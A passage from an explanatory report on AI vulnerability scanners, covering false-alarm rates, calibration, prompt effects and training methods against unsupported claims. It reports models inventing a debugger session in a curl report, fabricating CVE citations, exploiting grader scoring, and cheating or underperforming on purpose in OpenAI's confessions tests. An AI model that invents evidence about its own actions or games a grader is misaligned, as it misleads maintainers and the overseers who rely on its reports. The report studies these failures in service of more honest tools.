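Some of these losses should shrink as models improve. When newer models did the scan and validation, the system solved 19 of the 52 previously failed tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 writing the demonstrations, and 23 with GPT-5.5-cyber writing them. Both counts include crashes from unintended flaws. Microsoft plans to reuse the build instructions and sample inputs that OSS-Fuzz already has for many projects, which would make findings easier to prove.

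A strict requirement for proof would probably miss more on real projects than it does on CyberGym. The flaws in CyberGym's tests come from projects that Google tests by running them on huge numbers of inputs, so most are the kind that can make a program crash. MDASH also received a description of each flaw, which nobody has when looking for an unknown one.

Many serious flaws never cause a crash. A website may work normally while showing one customer's records to another, and proving that this is a flaw requires knowing who is allowed to see what. Kim says AI systems also struggle with code that doesn't correctly follow a formal specification, and with side channels, which reveal secrets indirectly, for instance through how long a calculation takes. Flaws that depend on timing are also hard to test. One of the Critical flaws that MDASH found in Windows requires an attacker to hit a very narrow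 time window.

A system could keep such findings separate instead of discarding them, and offer them to maintainers who have time to look. Joshua Rogers and Stanislav Fort did something similar in 2025 when they sent lists of possible problems to curl.

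## Experiments on false alarms and confidence in models that look for flaws

MDASH can check a suspected flaw by running the program, but someone who pastes code into a chatbot has only the chatbot's answer. It therefore matters how often such answers are wrong and whether the model gives any useful warning when they are. Experiments can measure both because the researchers see every answer.

### Wrong, overconfident or dishonest

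Reports from the field mix three failures. A model can misjudge the code, for instance by overlooking a length check and reporting an overflow. It can be overconfident, presenting a finding as certain when its findings of that kind are usually wrong. It can also describe tests or observations that never happened, such as the debugger session in the HTTP/3 report to curl.

Misjudging code isn't dishonest, and experienced human auditors do it too. Overconfidence is harder to classify. The label "confirmed" on five of Mythos's findings in curl misled readers, but Mythos may have had no better estimate to give. Only the invented debugger session is clearly a question of honesty, because whether a program ran is a matter of record and doesn't depend on judgement.

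Lying is a stronger charge, because a liar, by the usual definition, says something they believe is false in order to make someone else believe it. A model would meet that definition only if it internally represented that no program had run and described the crash anyway to convince the reader. Researchers could test for the first condition by asking the model neutrally whether it had run anything. If it correctly said no, it had access to the truth. They could test for the second by checking whether the model invents more evidence when a convincing report earns a reward.

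A model might also write a debugger session simply because bug reports often contain one. Curl's records fit either explanation. But a developer doesn't need to settle whether a model can lie before requiring it not to make false claims about its own actions.

Security researchers have done little work on this failure. In a survey of earlier research, *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026) call it "tool-use confabulation", which covers both inventing a tool's output and misreading it. They list it among the failures that lack dedicated studies. They cite only one paper as evidence, and they also cite that paper for a quite different finding about insecure code written by models.

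The survey proposes a score for how well a report supports its claim. An expert lists the conditions that must hold for the flaw to be real, and the score is the share of those conditions that the report supports with concrete evidence, such as a line of code or a record of the program running. This would expose vague reports, but it doesn't test whether the evidence is genuine, so an invented debugger session would raise the score.

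### Measuring calibration

Researchers usually measure overconfidence by expected calibration error. They sort a model's *N* answers into groups by stated confidence. For each group *b*, *n_b* is the number of answers, *conf_b* is their average stated confidence and *acc_b* is the share that are correct. Then:

calibration error = Σ_b (*n_b* / *N*) × |*acc_b* − *conf_b*|

As an illustration, suppose a tool produces 100 findings. It marks 60 as 90% certain, and 30 of those (50%) are real. It marks the other 40 as 50% certain, and 10 of those (25%) are real. Its calibration error is:

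0.6 × |0.50 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.25 − 0.50| = 0.24 + 0.10 = 0.34

On average, then, its stated confidence is 34 percentage points away from its accuracy.

Confidence scores can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. If the tool had marked all 100 findings as 40% certain, its calibration error would be zero, since 40 of them are real, but a maintainer couldn't tell which to read first. The badly calibrated labels at least put the better findings on top. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore treats discrimination, the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones, as a separate property.

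### Two tests from 2025

Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a flaw he had already found by hand. It was a use-after-free in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, a short description of the threat model, and the type of flaw to look for. He then ran the same request 100 times.

o3 found the flaw in 8 runs and concluded in 66 that the code had no bug. Another 28 reports were false. These numbers add up to 102, which Heelan does not explain. Of the 36 reports that alleged a flaw, 22% were correct. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never did.

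Heelan had told o3 to report nothing rather than risk a false alarm, but he had not tested whether this helped, and he compared his instructions to saying a prayer. He found that o3's output read like a concise bug report written by a person, while Sonnet 3.7's read more like a work log. The reports from o3 were usually easier to follow, but they would show a maintainer less of how the model reached its conclusion.

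When Heelan supplied about 12,000 lines of code, o3 found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs. It also found a similar flaw he had not known about, CVE-2025-37899. He put the ratio of useful to useless output at about 1 to 50. Some of o3's reports showed that the fix he had proposed for the original flaw was inadequate. He thought o3 was already worth using for an expert who could check its output.

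*Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) reports a broader test by Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning software. Semgrep ran two coding agents, Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4 and Codex with o4-mini, on 11 large open-source web applications written in Python. Its researchers checked all 445 findings by hand and tested most of them against the running software.

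| | Findings | Real | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all types | 330 | 46 | 14% |
| Claude Code, access to other users' data | 59 | 13 | 22% |
| Claude Code, database injection | 38 | 2 | 5% |
| Codex, all types | 115 | 21 | 18% |
| Codex, access to files outside the permitted folder | 17 | 8 | 47% |
| Codex, scripts injected into web pages | 28 | 0 | 0% |

The agents did worst where they had to follow a user's input through several files. Results also depended on the application. In one application, all ten of Claude Code's findings about access to other users' data were correct, but in another, all seven were wrong. Some false alarms were harmless, such as advice to protect a database query that was already safe.

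Semgrep tested newer models in June 2026 and reported the results in *3.5x more true positives* (2026). Its product, which uses conventional analysis to tell a model where to look, found 3.5 times as many real flaws as a carefully written prompt, with similar precision, so the added analysis mainly reduced the number of missed flaws. Semgrep had an obvious interest in this result because it was testing its own product.

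Other vendors report much better precision, partly because they count fewer findings. Leano (2026), in *Xint's False Positive Rate*, gives a false-alarm rate of 18% to 22% for the company's scanner. In OpenSSL, the scanner flagged 411 possible flaws and rated 17 Critical. A researcher demonstrated 14 of the 17, which produces the 18% figure. That calculation leaves out the other 394 findings, whereas Semgrep counted everything its agents reported.

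### False alarms on repaired code

A stricter test is to show a model the same function before and after a security fix. A model that can identify the flaw should label the first version vulnerable and the second safe, even though the two may differ by only one line. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 435 such pairs in C and C++ and asked whether each version was safe or vulnerable.

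When asked a neutral question, GPT-5.2 flagged 90% of the flawed functions and 86% of the repaired ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 73% and 63%, respectively. Both models' precision was close to 50%, about the same as guessing on a set where half the functions are flawed.

The test is harder than ordinary scanning in some ways, because the models were given each function without the rest of the program, ran no code, and were limited to ten words of explanation. Repaired functions look far more suspicious than average code, so the 86% is not an estimate of how often GPT-5.2 would flag a randomly chosen sound function. The models tested are also well behind the best models of late 2026.

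A flag on repaired code is not always a false alarm, because the function can contain a second flaw. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, therefore compared models' explanations with the known cause of each flaw. They tested ten models on 114 vulnerabilities and their fixes. GPT-5 judged the explanations, and people checked a sample of its judgements. They did not count a flag on repaired code as a false alarm if the model's explanation recognised the fix or did not allege the repaired flaw.

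The study also found that the model gave the wrong reason for 30.3% of correct verdicts. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but blamed a harmless line and described the faulty one as good practice. A benchmark that records only the verdict would count this as a success, but a maintainer would check the harmless line, find nothing wrong and probably reject the report.

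Models may flag repaired code because they have learned what risky code looks like instead of what makes it dangerous. *Cyber-JEV* (2026) found evidence of this in a model trained for triage, which had learned the style of particular projects and flagged 94% of 1,924 harmless functions from files that also contained flawed ones. Training on both repaired functions and their unchanged neighbours lowered the rate to 41.5%. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) found that models trained without explicit reasoning also raised a very large number of false alarms on repaired code, while models trained to reason missed more real flaws.

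### Prompts that presuppose a flaw

Semgrep told the agents in its prompt that someone had already reported "several" vulnerabilities of a given type, and asked them to find every one. That wording could push the agents to keep looking until they found something. Semgrep didn't compare it with a neutral prompt, but Shahriar and colleagues varied the wording while keeping the code the same.

| Model | Neutral question | Told that false alarms cause delays | Asked to identify violations of security guidelines |
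|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90% / 86% | 69% / 67% | 94% / 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% / 63% | 53% / 49% | 92% / 92% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33% / 28% | 21% / 17% | 65% / 64% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91% / 91% | 54% / 57% | 97% / 99% |

*Each cell gives the share of flawed functions flagged, then the share of repaired functions flagged.*

Wording changed how readily the models flagged code, but hardly changed how well they told flawed code from repaired code. Across all of Shahriar and colleagues' tests, a wording that made a model catch 10 percentage points more of the flawed functions typically made it flag about 10 points more of the repaired ones. Instructions like Heelan's may therefore suppress real findings along with false ones, though his test did not include a run without them for comparison.

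Some of the new flags came with invented reasons. When the prompt attributed the code to a senior security engineer, GPT-5.2 changed its verdict on nine flawed functions from safe to vulnerable. The new verdicts were correct, but GPT-5.2 named the actual flaw in only two cases and was clearly wrong about it in five. One function could crash on duplicate names, but GPT-5.2 described a memory problem that did not exist.

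A model won't necessarily accept a claim that code is flawed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged far more functions when told that an automated analysis had marked the code "VULNERABLE" than when told it had marked the code "SAFE", but GPT-5.2 flagged fewer.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested more specific claims on eleven configurations of Chinese models. They gave each model notes from a code analyser, some of which they had falsified. A false note might claim that a repaired function lacked the check added by the fix, or that a flawed function had the check it was missing.

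The false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. One DeepSeek model correctly cleared 67% of repaired functions when given true notes about the code, and 79% when given a false alarm. It had usually examined the line in question and found the check. False assurances were more harmful, lowering the share of real flaws that some models caught by as much as 19 percentage points. The DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

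The results probably differ because a model can check a claim about a particular line, but has nothing specific to disprove when it is told that the code contains "several" flaws or is asked to identify violations.

Liu and Gao also asked the DeepSeek model to check each note in a separate step. It then refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. So it could often have recognized false assurances earlier but hadn't checked them. However, it also rejected 45% of the true warnings. A second model that checks findings can therefore dismiss real flaws too, as MDASH's agents did.

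### Does the stated confidence mean anything?

Most research on models' stated confidence uses general questions, so it is only indirect evidence about vulnerability reports. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) calls calibration underexplored in software engineering. It claims to be the first study to compare a model's confidence with the security of model-written code, but writing code is a different task from finding flaws in someone else's.

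In general tests, language models' stated confidence has been a poor guide to their accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier work consistently found models overconfident, whatever the subject and however researchers asked for their confidence. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models that answered only 16% to 29% of difficult multiple-choice questions correctly stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Much more accurate models may be less overconfident simply because they are wrong less often. But *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a research programme that tested seven leading models and judged every model's stated confidence uninformative.

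*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) gives some reason to doubt Ding and colleagues' argument that models, unlike people, cannot recognise that they might be wrong. Training cut one model's calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while its accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The paper concludes that the model already contained a signal of its own uncertainty and that training helped the model express it. If this is also true of models that look for vulnerabilities, a confident false report may leave out uncertainty that the model could have been trained to express.

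### Scanners that disagree

Someone who doesn't trust a model's confidence could rerun the scan or try another tool to see whether the finding comes back. Markovic (2026), in *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*, reports that three AI scanners Contrast Security ran on the same code agreed on 5% of findings. One scanner, run three times on identical code, reproduced 17% of its own findings. Contrast has a commercial interest in casting doubt on such scans, and the article gives little detail about the method. The percentages also depend heavily on what counts as the same finding, since two tools can describe one flaw very differently.

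Semgrep saw similar variation when three identical runs on one application produced 3, 6 and 11 findings that only partly overlapped, though repeated runs eventually produced the same findings again. Semgrep suspects that agents lose details when they summarise a large program to fit it into their working memory.

Low agreement between runs doesn't show that most findings are false. Heelan's flaw was real, yet o3 found it in only 8% of runs. If the runs were independent, a second run would have confirmed a correct report only 8% of the time, so anyone who discarded unconfirmed findings would nearly always have discarded the real flaw.

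This also helps explain how the kernel's security team could receive duplicates every day even though two scans rarely agree. Suppose 50 people each scan the same code once, and each scan has an 8% chance of finding a particular flaw. On average, four people will find it, and the chance that at least two will is about 92%.

### Comparing the experiments with the field

In the 2025 tests, 14% to 22% of findings were correct, even when specialists chose the prompts. People who forwarded findings unchecked would therefore have sent mostly false reports, which fits what maintainers saw that year. Curl's confirmation rate fell below 5%.

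The 2026 experiments are harder to reconcile with results from real projects. GPT-5.2 could barely tell repaired functions from flawed ones, yet 91% of the findings that curl received from Anthropic's scanner in November described real problems. The scanner used different models, could examine the whole program, and supplied a reproducer with each report. In the experiments, models judged single functions unaided, so the results are a poor guide to the precision of a system that tests its findings.

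These experiments also provide little evidence about overclaimed reports. In the tests on repaired code, a function counts as flawed if a project once published a security fix for it, so the model never has to apply a threat model. None of the tests measured how often a model invents a crash or a debugger session, so they can't explain why reports with such inventions nearly disappeared at curl.

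How reporters use a model also matters. Some may have written prompts that presupposed a flaw, as Semgrep's did, or repeated a request until the model reported one. At the rates in Heelan's test, someone who kept asking o3 until it reported a flaw would have needed about three attempts on average, and the report would have been false nearly four times in five.

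## Proposals to train models to hold back unsupported claims

Some researchers want to train models to make fewer claims they can't support, whereas reputation scores, duplicate checks and test runs deal with false findings after a model has produced them. Most of this training research uses trivia and mathematics questions, which have known answers, and little of it covers vulnerability detection.

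### Why tests reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one. Under these rules, a student with any chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing than by leaving the question blank. With a 10% chance, for example, guessing earns an average of 0.1 points and a blank earns 0.

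The researchers examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's software patch works. Developers use such scores to decide which models and training methods to keep, so they tend to favour models that guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini despite getting more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

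A chatbot asked to find a flaw may be in the same position as the student if its training never rewarded it for answering that it found nothing. That would help explain why people could so easily get false reports to send to curl, but nobody has tested this explanation on those reports.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and scoring the answer accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its average score for answering is:

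*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

At *t* = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives this penalty as 2, and the 2026 version corrects it.) A model with an 80% chance of being right would gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. With a 60% chance, it would lose 0.6 points on average, so the better response is "I don't know".

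This scoring could apply to vulnerability reports if each finding counted as an answer and silence counted as "I don't know". In Semgrep's 2025 test, Claude Code produced 46 real findings and 284 false ones. It would score 46 points on a test that counts only real flaws. At *t* = 0.75, where each false finding loses three points, it would score 46 − 3 × 284 = −806, far below the zero an agent would get for reporting nothing.

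The question has to state the threshold because it otherwise doesn't indicate whether the user wants a best guess. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The models declined more questions when the stated threshold was higher, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may respond better.

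The same experiment shows how scoring can discourage a useful safeguard. The researchers had each model answer twice and decline if its answers disagreed. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the question stated a 1-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

### Training a model to follow the threshold

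Developers can also use the scoring rule as a reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. An early attempt to train one model on many thresholds failed because the model behaved the same way whatever threshold was in the prompt.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to a common training algorithm. The algorithm has the model answer each question several times, compares the scores within that group, and rescales the differences to a standard size. If a group contains only wrong answers and refusals, the rescaling gives a 9-point penalty the same effect as a 1-point penalty. Most groups contained only one or two kinds of outcome, so the model had little chance to learn what the threshold meant.

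The researchers removed the rescaling, but without it the penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1, and a few huge penalties can destabilise training. They therefore shrank all the points at high thresholds by a common factor, and shrank them further as training went on. This doesn't change which choice is best, because it multiplies every score by the same positive number.

Their small Qwen model learned to adjust to the stated threshold. When the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% required by the prompt. By these averages, wrong answers fell from roughly 26% of all questions to 10%, but right answers also fell, from 55% to 41%.

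### Rewards for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, take a different approach, in which the model always answers but also states its confidence. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared gap between the stated confidence *q* and that outcome:

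reward = outcome − (*q* − outcome)²

An answer given with 90% confidence scores 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 points if it is right and 0 − 0.9² = −0.81 points if it is wrong.

If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is:

*p* × [1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*) × *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is zero when *q* equals *p* and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its actual chance of being right. For example, a model with a 20% chance of being right averages 0.04 points if it states 20% and −0.52 points if it states 95%. Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

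A reward for calibration alone would not have this second property, because a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and receive a perfect calibration score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports similar behavior under some confidence rewards. Models declined to answer because the grader counted that as wrong, which made the outcome easy to predict.

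Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Model | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error, other questions |
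|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for calibration too (RLCR) | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy. It also made stated confidence more useful for ranking answers. After RLCR, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about 69% of the time, up from chance level after ordinary training. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty was a poor substitute, lowering its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

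On unfamiliar kinds of questions, the RLCR model's confidence was still 21 percentage points off on average, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. A model trained this way on trivia might therefore be badly calibrated when it looks for vulnerabilities. Later work such as *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the squared-gap penalty and also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

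### Training models to confess

A calibrated model can still invent evidence. Its report could describe a debugger session that never took place and give an accurate confidence of 5%. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that more directly addresses a model's false claims about what it did.

After the model has answered, a further message asks it for a "confession". In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so admitting to cheating does not lower that reward.

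OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and ran tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as hallucinating, disobeying instructions and cheating on tasks. On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases. That figure seems to be a share of all test cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed would be higher.

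One example resembles the invented evidence in vulnerability reports. A user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model couldn't count reliably, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the number was correct. In its confession, it wrote that the counts were wrong.

A model might also learn to fool the grader that scores its confessions. OpenAI tested this by training both the main answers and the confessions against a weak grader that was bad at counting. The main answers increasingly fooled the grader, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed in nearly every case where it had failed.

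In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a programming task to explain why a model that cheats might still confess honestly. If the model has a 10% chance of solving the task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, cheating earns more reward. A lie in the confession might also work 50% of the time, but the model can easily show how it cheated, and the grader can easily check that. Honesty earns more reward in the confession as long as an honest confession convinces the grader more than half the time.

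A follow-up test compared confessions before and after training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to report plainly that it had failed an instruction, where before it might only have reported being unsure. Results got worse on a test of deliberate underperformance, mostly because the model reported giving wrong answers but didn't explain why.

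If these results carried over to vulnerability reports, a confession might reveal that a model had never run the program whose crash it described. Confessions would help much less with unintentional misreadings of code. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as when the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. A model that overlooked a length check and reported an overflow would therefore probably not confess the error. Confessions also reveal bad behaviour only after it has happened, and OpenAI presents the method as a small proof of concept.

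### Training vulnerability detectors

Reinforcement learning is already common in security research, but often for purposes other than discouraging unsupported claims. *Reinforcement Learning for Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a systematic review, describes agents rewarded for discovering relevant program behaviour, for instance by choosing better inputs for fuzzing. Far fewer published studies penalise a detector for false alarms, and hardly any reward it for honest confidence or for declining to answer.

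The most detailed study is *From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026), which trained a small Qwen model on C and C++ functions from before and after security fixes, together with surrounding code such as the functions they call. It compared several rewards. The simplest gave 1 point for correctly labelling a function vulnerable or safe and subtracted 1 point for a wrong label, so it penalised false alarms and missed flaws equally.

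This simple reward led the model to exploit the scoring, because a lucky guess with faulty reasoning earned the full reward. The researchers report substantial gains from a stricter version, which gave the point only if another model, acting as judge, found that the explanation matched the known cause of the flaw. A more detailed reward, based on a checklist for each flaw, made training more efficient but took more work to prepare. *VULPO* (2025) likewise has a judge compare a model's analysis with the public record of each flaw, to reward good reasoning as well as the right verdict.

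Li, Yu and Wang also found that one way of preparing a model for reinforcement learning teaches it to fabricate. Before reinforcement learning, developers often train a small model to imitate analyses written by a larger one. Earlier projects had shown the larger model the CVE entry and the patch to make sure that its analysis was correct. A small model trained on those analyses, but given only code, learned to cite CVE identifiers and types of flaw unrelated to the code. The alternative was to show the larger model only the code, let it try eight times, and keep the analyses that a judge accepted. The small model trained on these was about three times as likely to judge both versions of a function correctly.

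None of these rewards lets the detector decline to answer. With 1 point at stake either way, its best strategy is to call a function vulnerable whenever that seems more likely than not, even at 51%. Half of the training functions were vulnerable, a far higher share than in ordinary code, so a detector that did well in training could still raise many false alarms on a real project.

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) offers some evidence that specialised training helps. General-purpose models wrongly flagged 15% to 46% of safe samples, while a model specialised for defence flagged 9.7% and had the best overall detection score. The paper compared finished models, so its results don't show whether penalising false alarms in training made the difference. Such gains may also be fragile. *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability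 Detection* (2026) found that a detector's false-alarm rate depended on the combination of code formats used in training and in deployment, and that detectors partly memorise surface features of code.

### No list of flawless code

Unlike a sum, which a grader can check, a real program cannot be certified free of flaws. Code can still contain a second flaw after the first is repaired, so training that penalises a model for every flaw it reports in repaired code will sometimes penalise a correct report.

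In their evaluation, Li, Yu and Wang accept any answer on repaired code that doesn't allege the flaw just fixed. A detector can report a different, nonexistent flaw and still be counted as correct, so their precision figures are an upper limit, as they acknowledge. On the flawed version, they count only the known vulnerability. This kind of scoring would have recorded a miss when Heelan tested o3 on one flaw in the Linux kernel and it found another, CVE-2025-37899.

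Running the program would settle some cases, but Li, Yu and Wang point out that old vulnerabilities are hard to reproduce in large numbers because each depends on particular software versions.

### No shared definition of a vulnerability

Even a perfect record of which findings are real bugs would not provide the right labels, because a real bug may not be a vulnerability. Suppose a trainer applied Kalai and colleagues' rule, with *t* = 0.75, to the 45 findings that curl received from Anthropic's scanner in November 2026. If any real bug counts as a right answer, 41 findings were right and 4 wrong, for a score of 41 − 4 × 3 = 29. If only vulnerabilities count, 5 were right and 40 wrong, for a score of 5 − 40 × 3 = −115. Training on the first score would encourage the scanner to keep reporting such findings, while training on the second would teach it to stop.

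Labels from public CVE records mix the standards of many projects. They can also go out of date, as they did when curl raised its threshold for Low-severity flaws in autumn 2026. A model trained on the average of these decisions might still misjudge which flaws a particular project wants reported.

### Real flaws that a penalty would silence

A high threshold can also cause a model to withhold reports of real flaws. At *t* = 0.75, a model should withhold a finding that is 60% likely to be real, even if the flaw would let an attacker take over the machine and most maintainers would probably want to know about it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the question, the application and the users.

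People also differ in how many false alarms they will accept. Heelan could put up with o3's roughly 50 useless outputs for each useful one, but a volunteer with three hours a week could not. A model that states its confidence in each claim suits both better than one that withholds doubtful claims, because each person can choose a cut-off, but only if the confidence figures are accurate for the code in question.

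Better training would not remove a careless reporter's incentive to send weak reports either. In the earlier bounty example, any report with more than a 1 in 500 chance of being right was worth sending. If a well-calibrated model gave a finding a 5% chance of being right, that reporter would still have reason to send it, and could delete the estimate before doing so.
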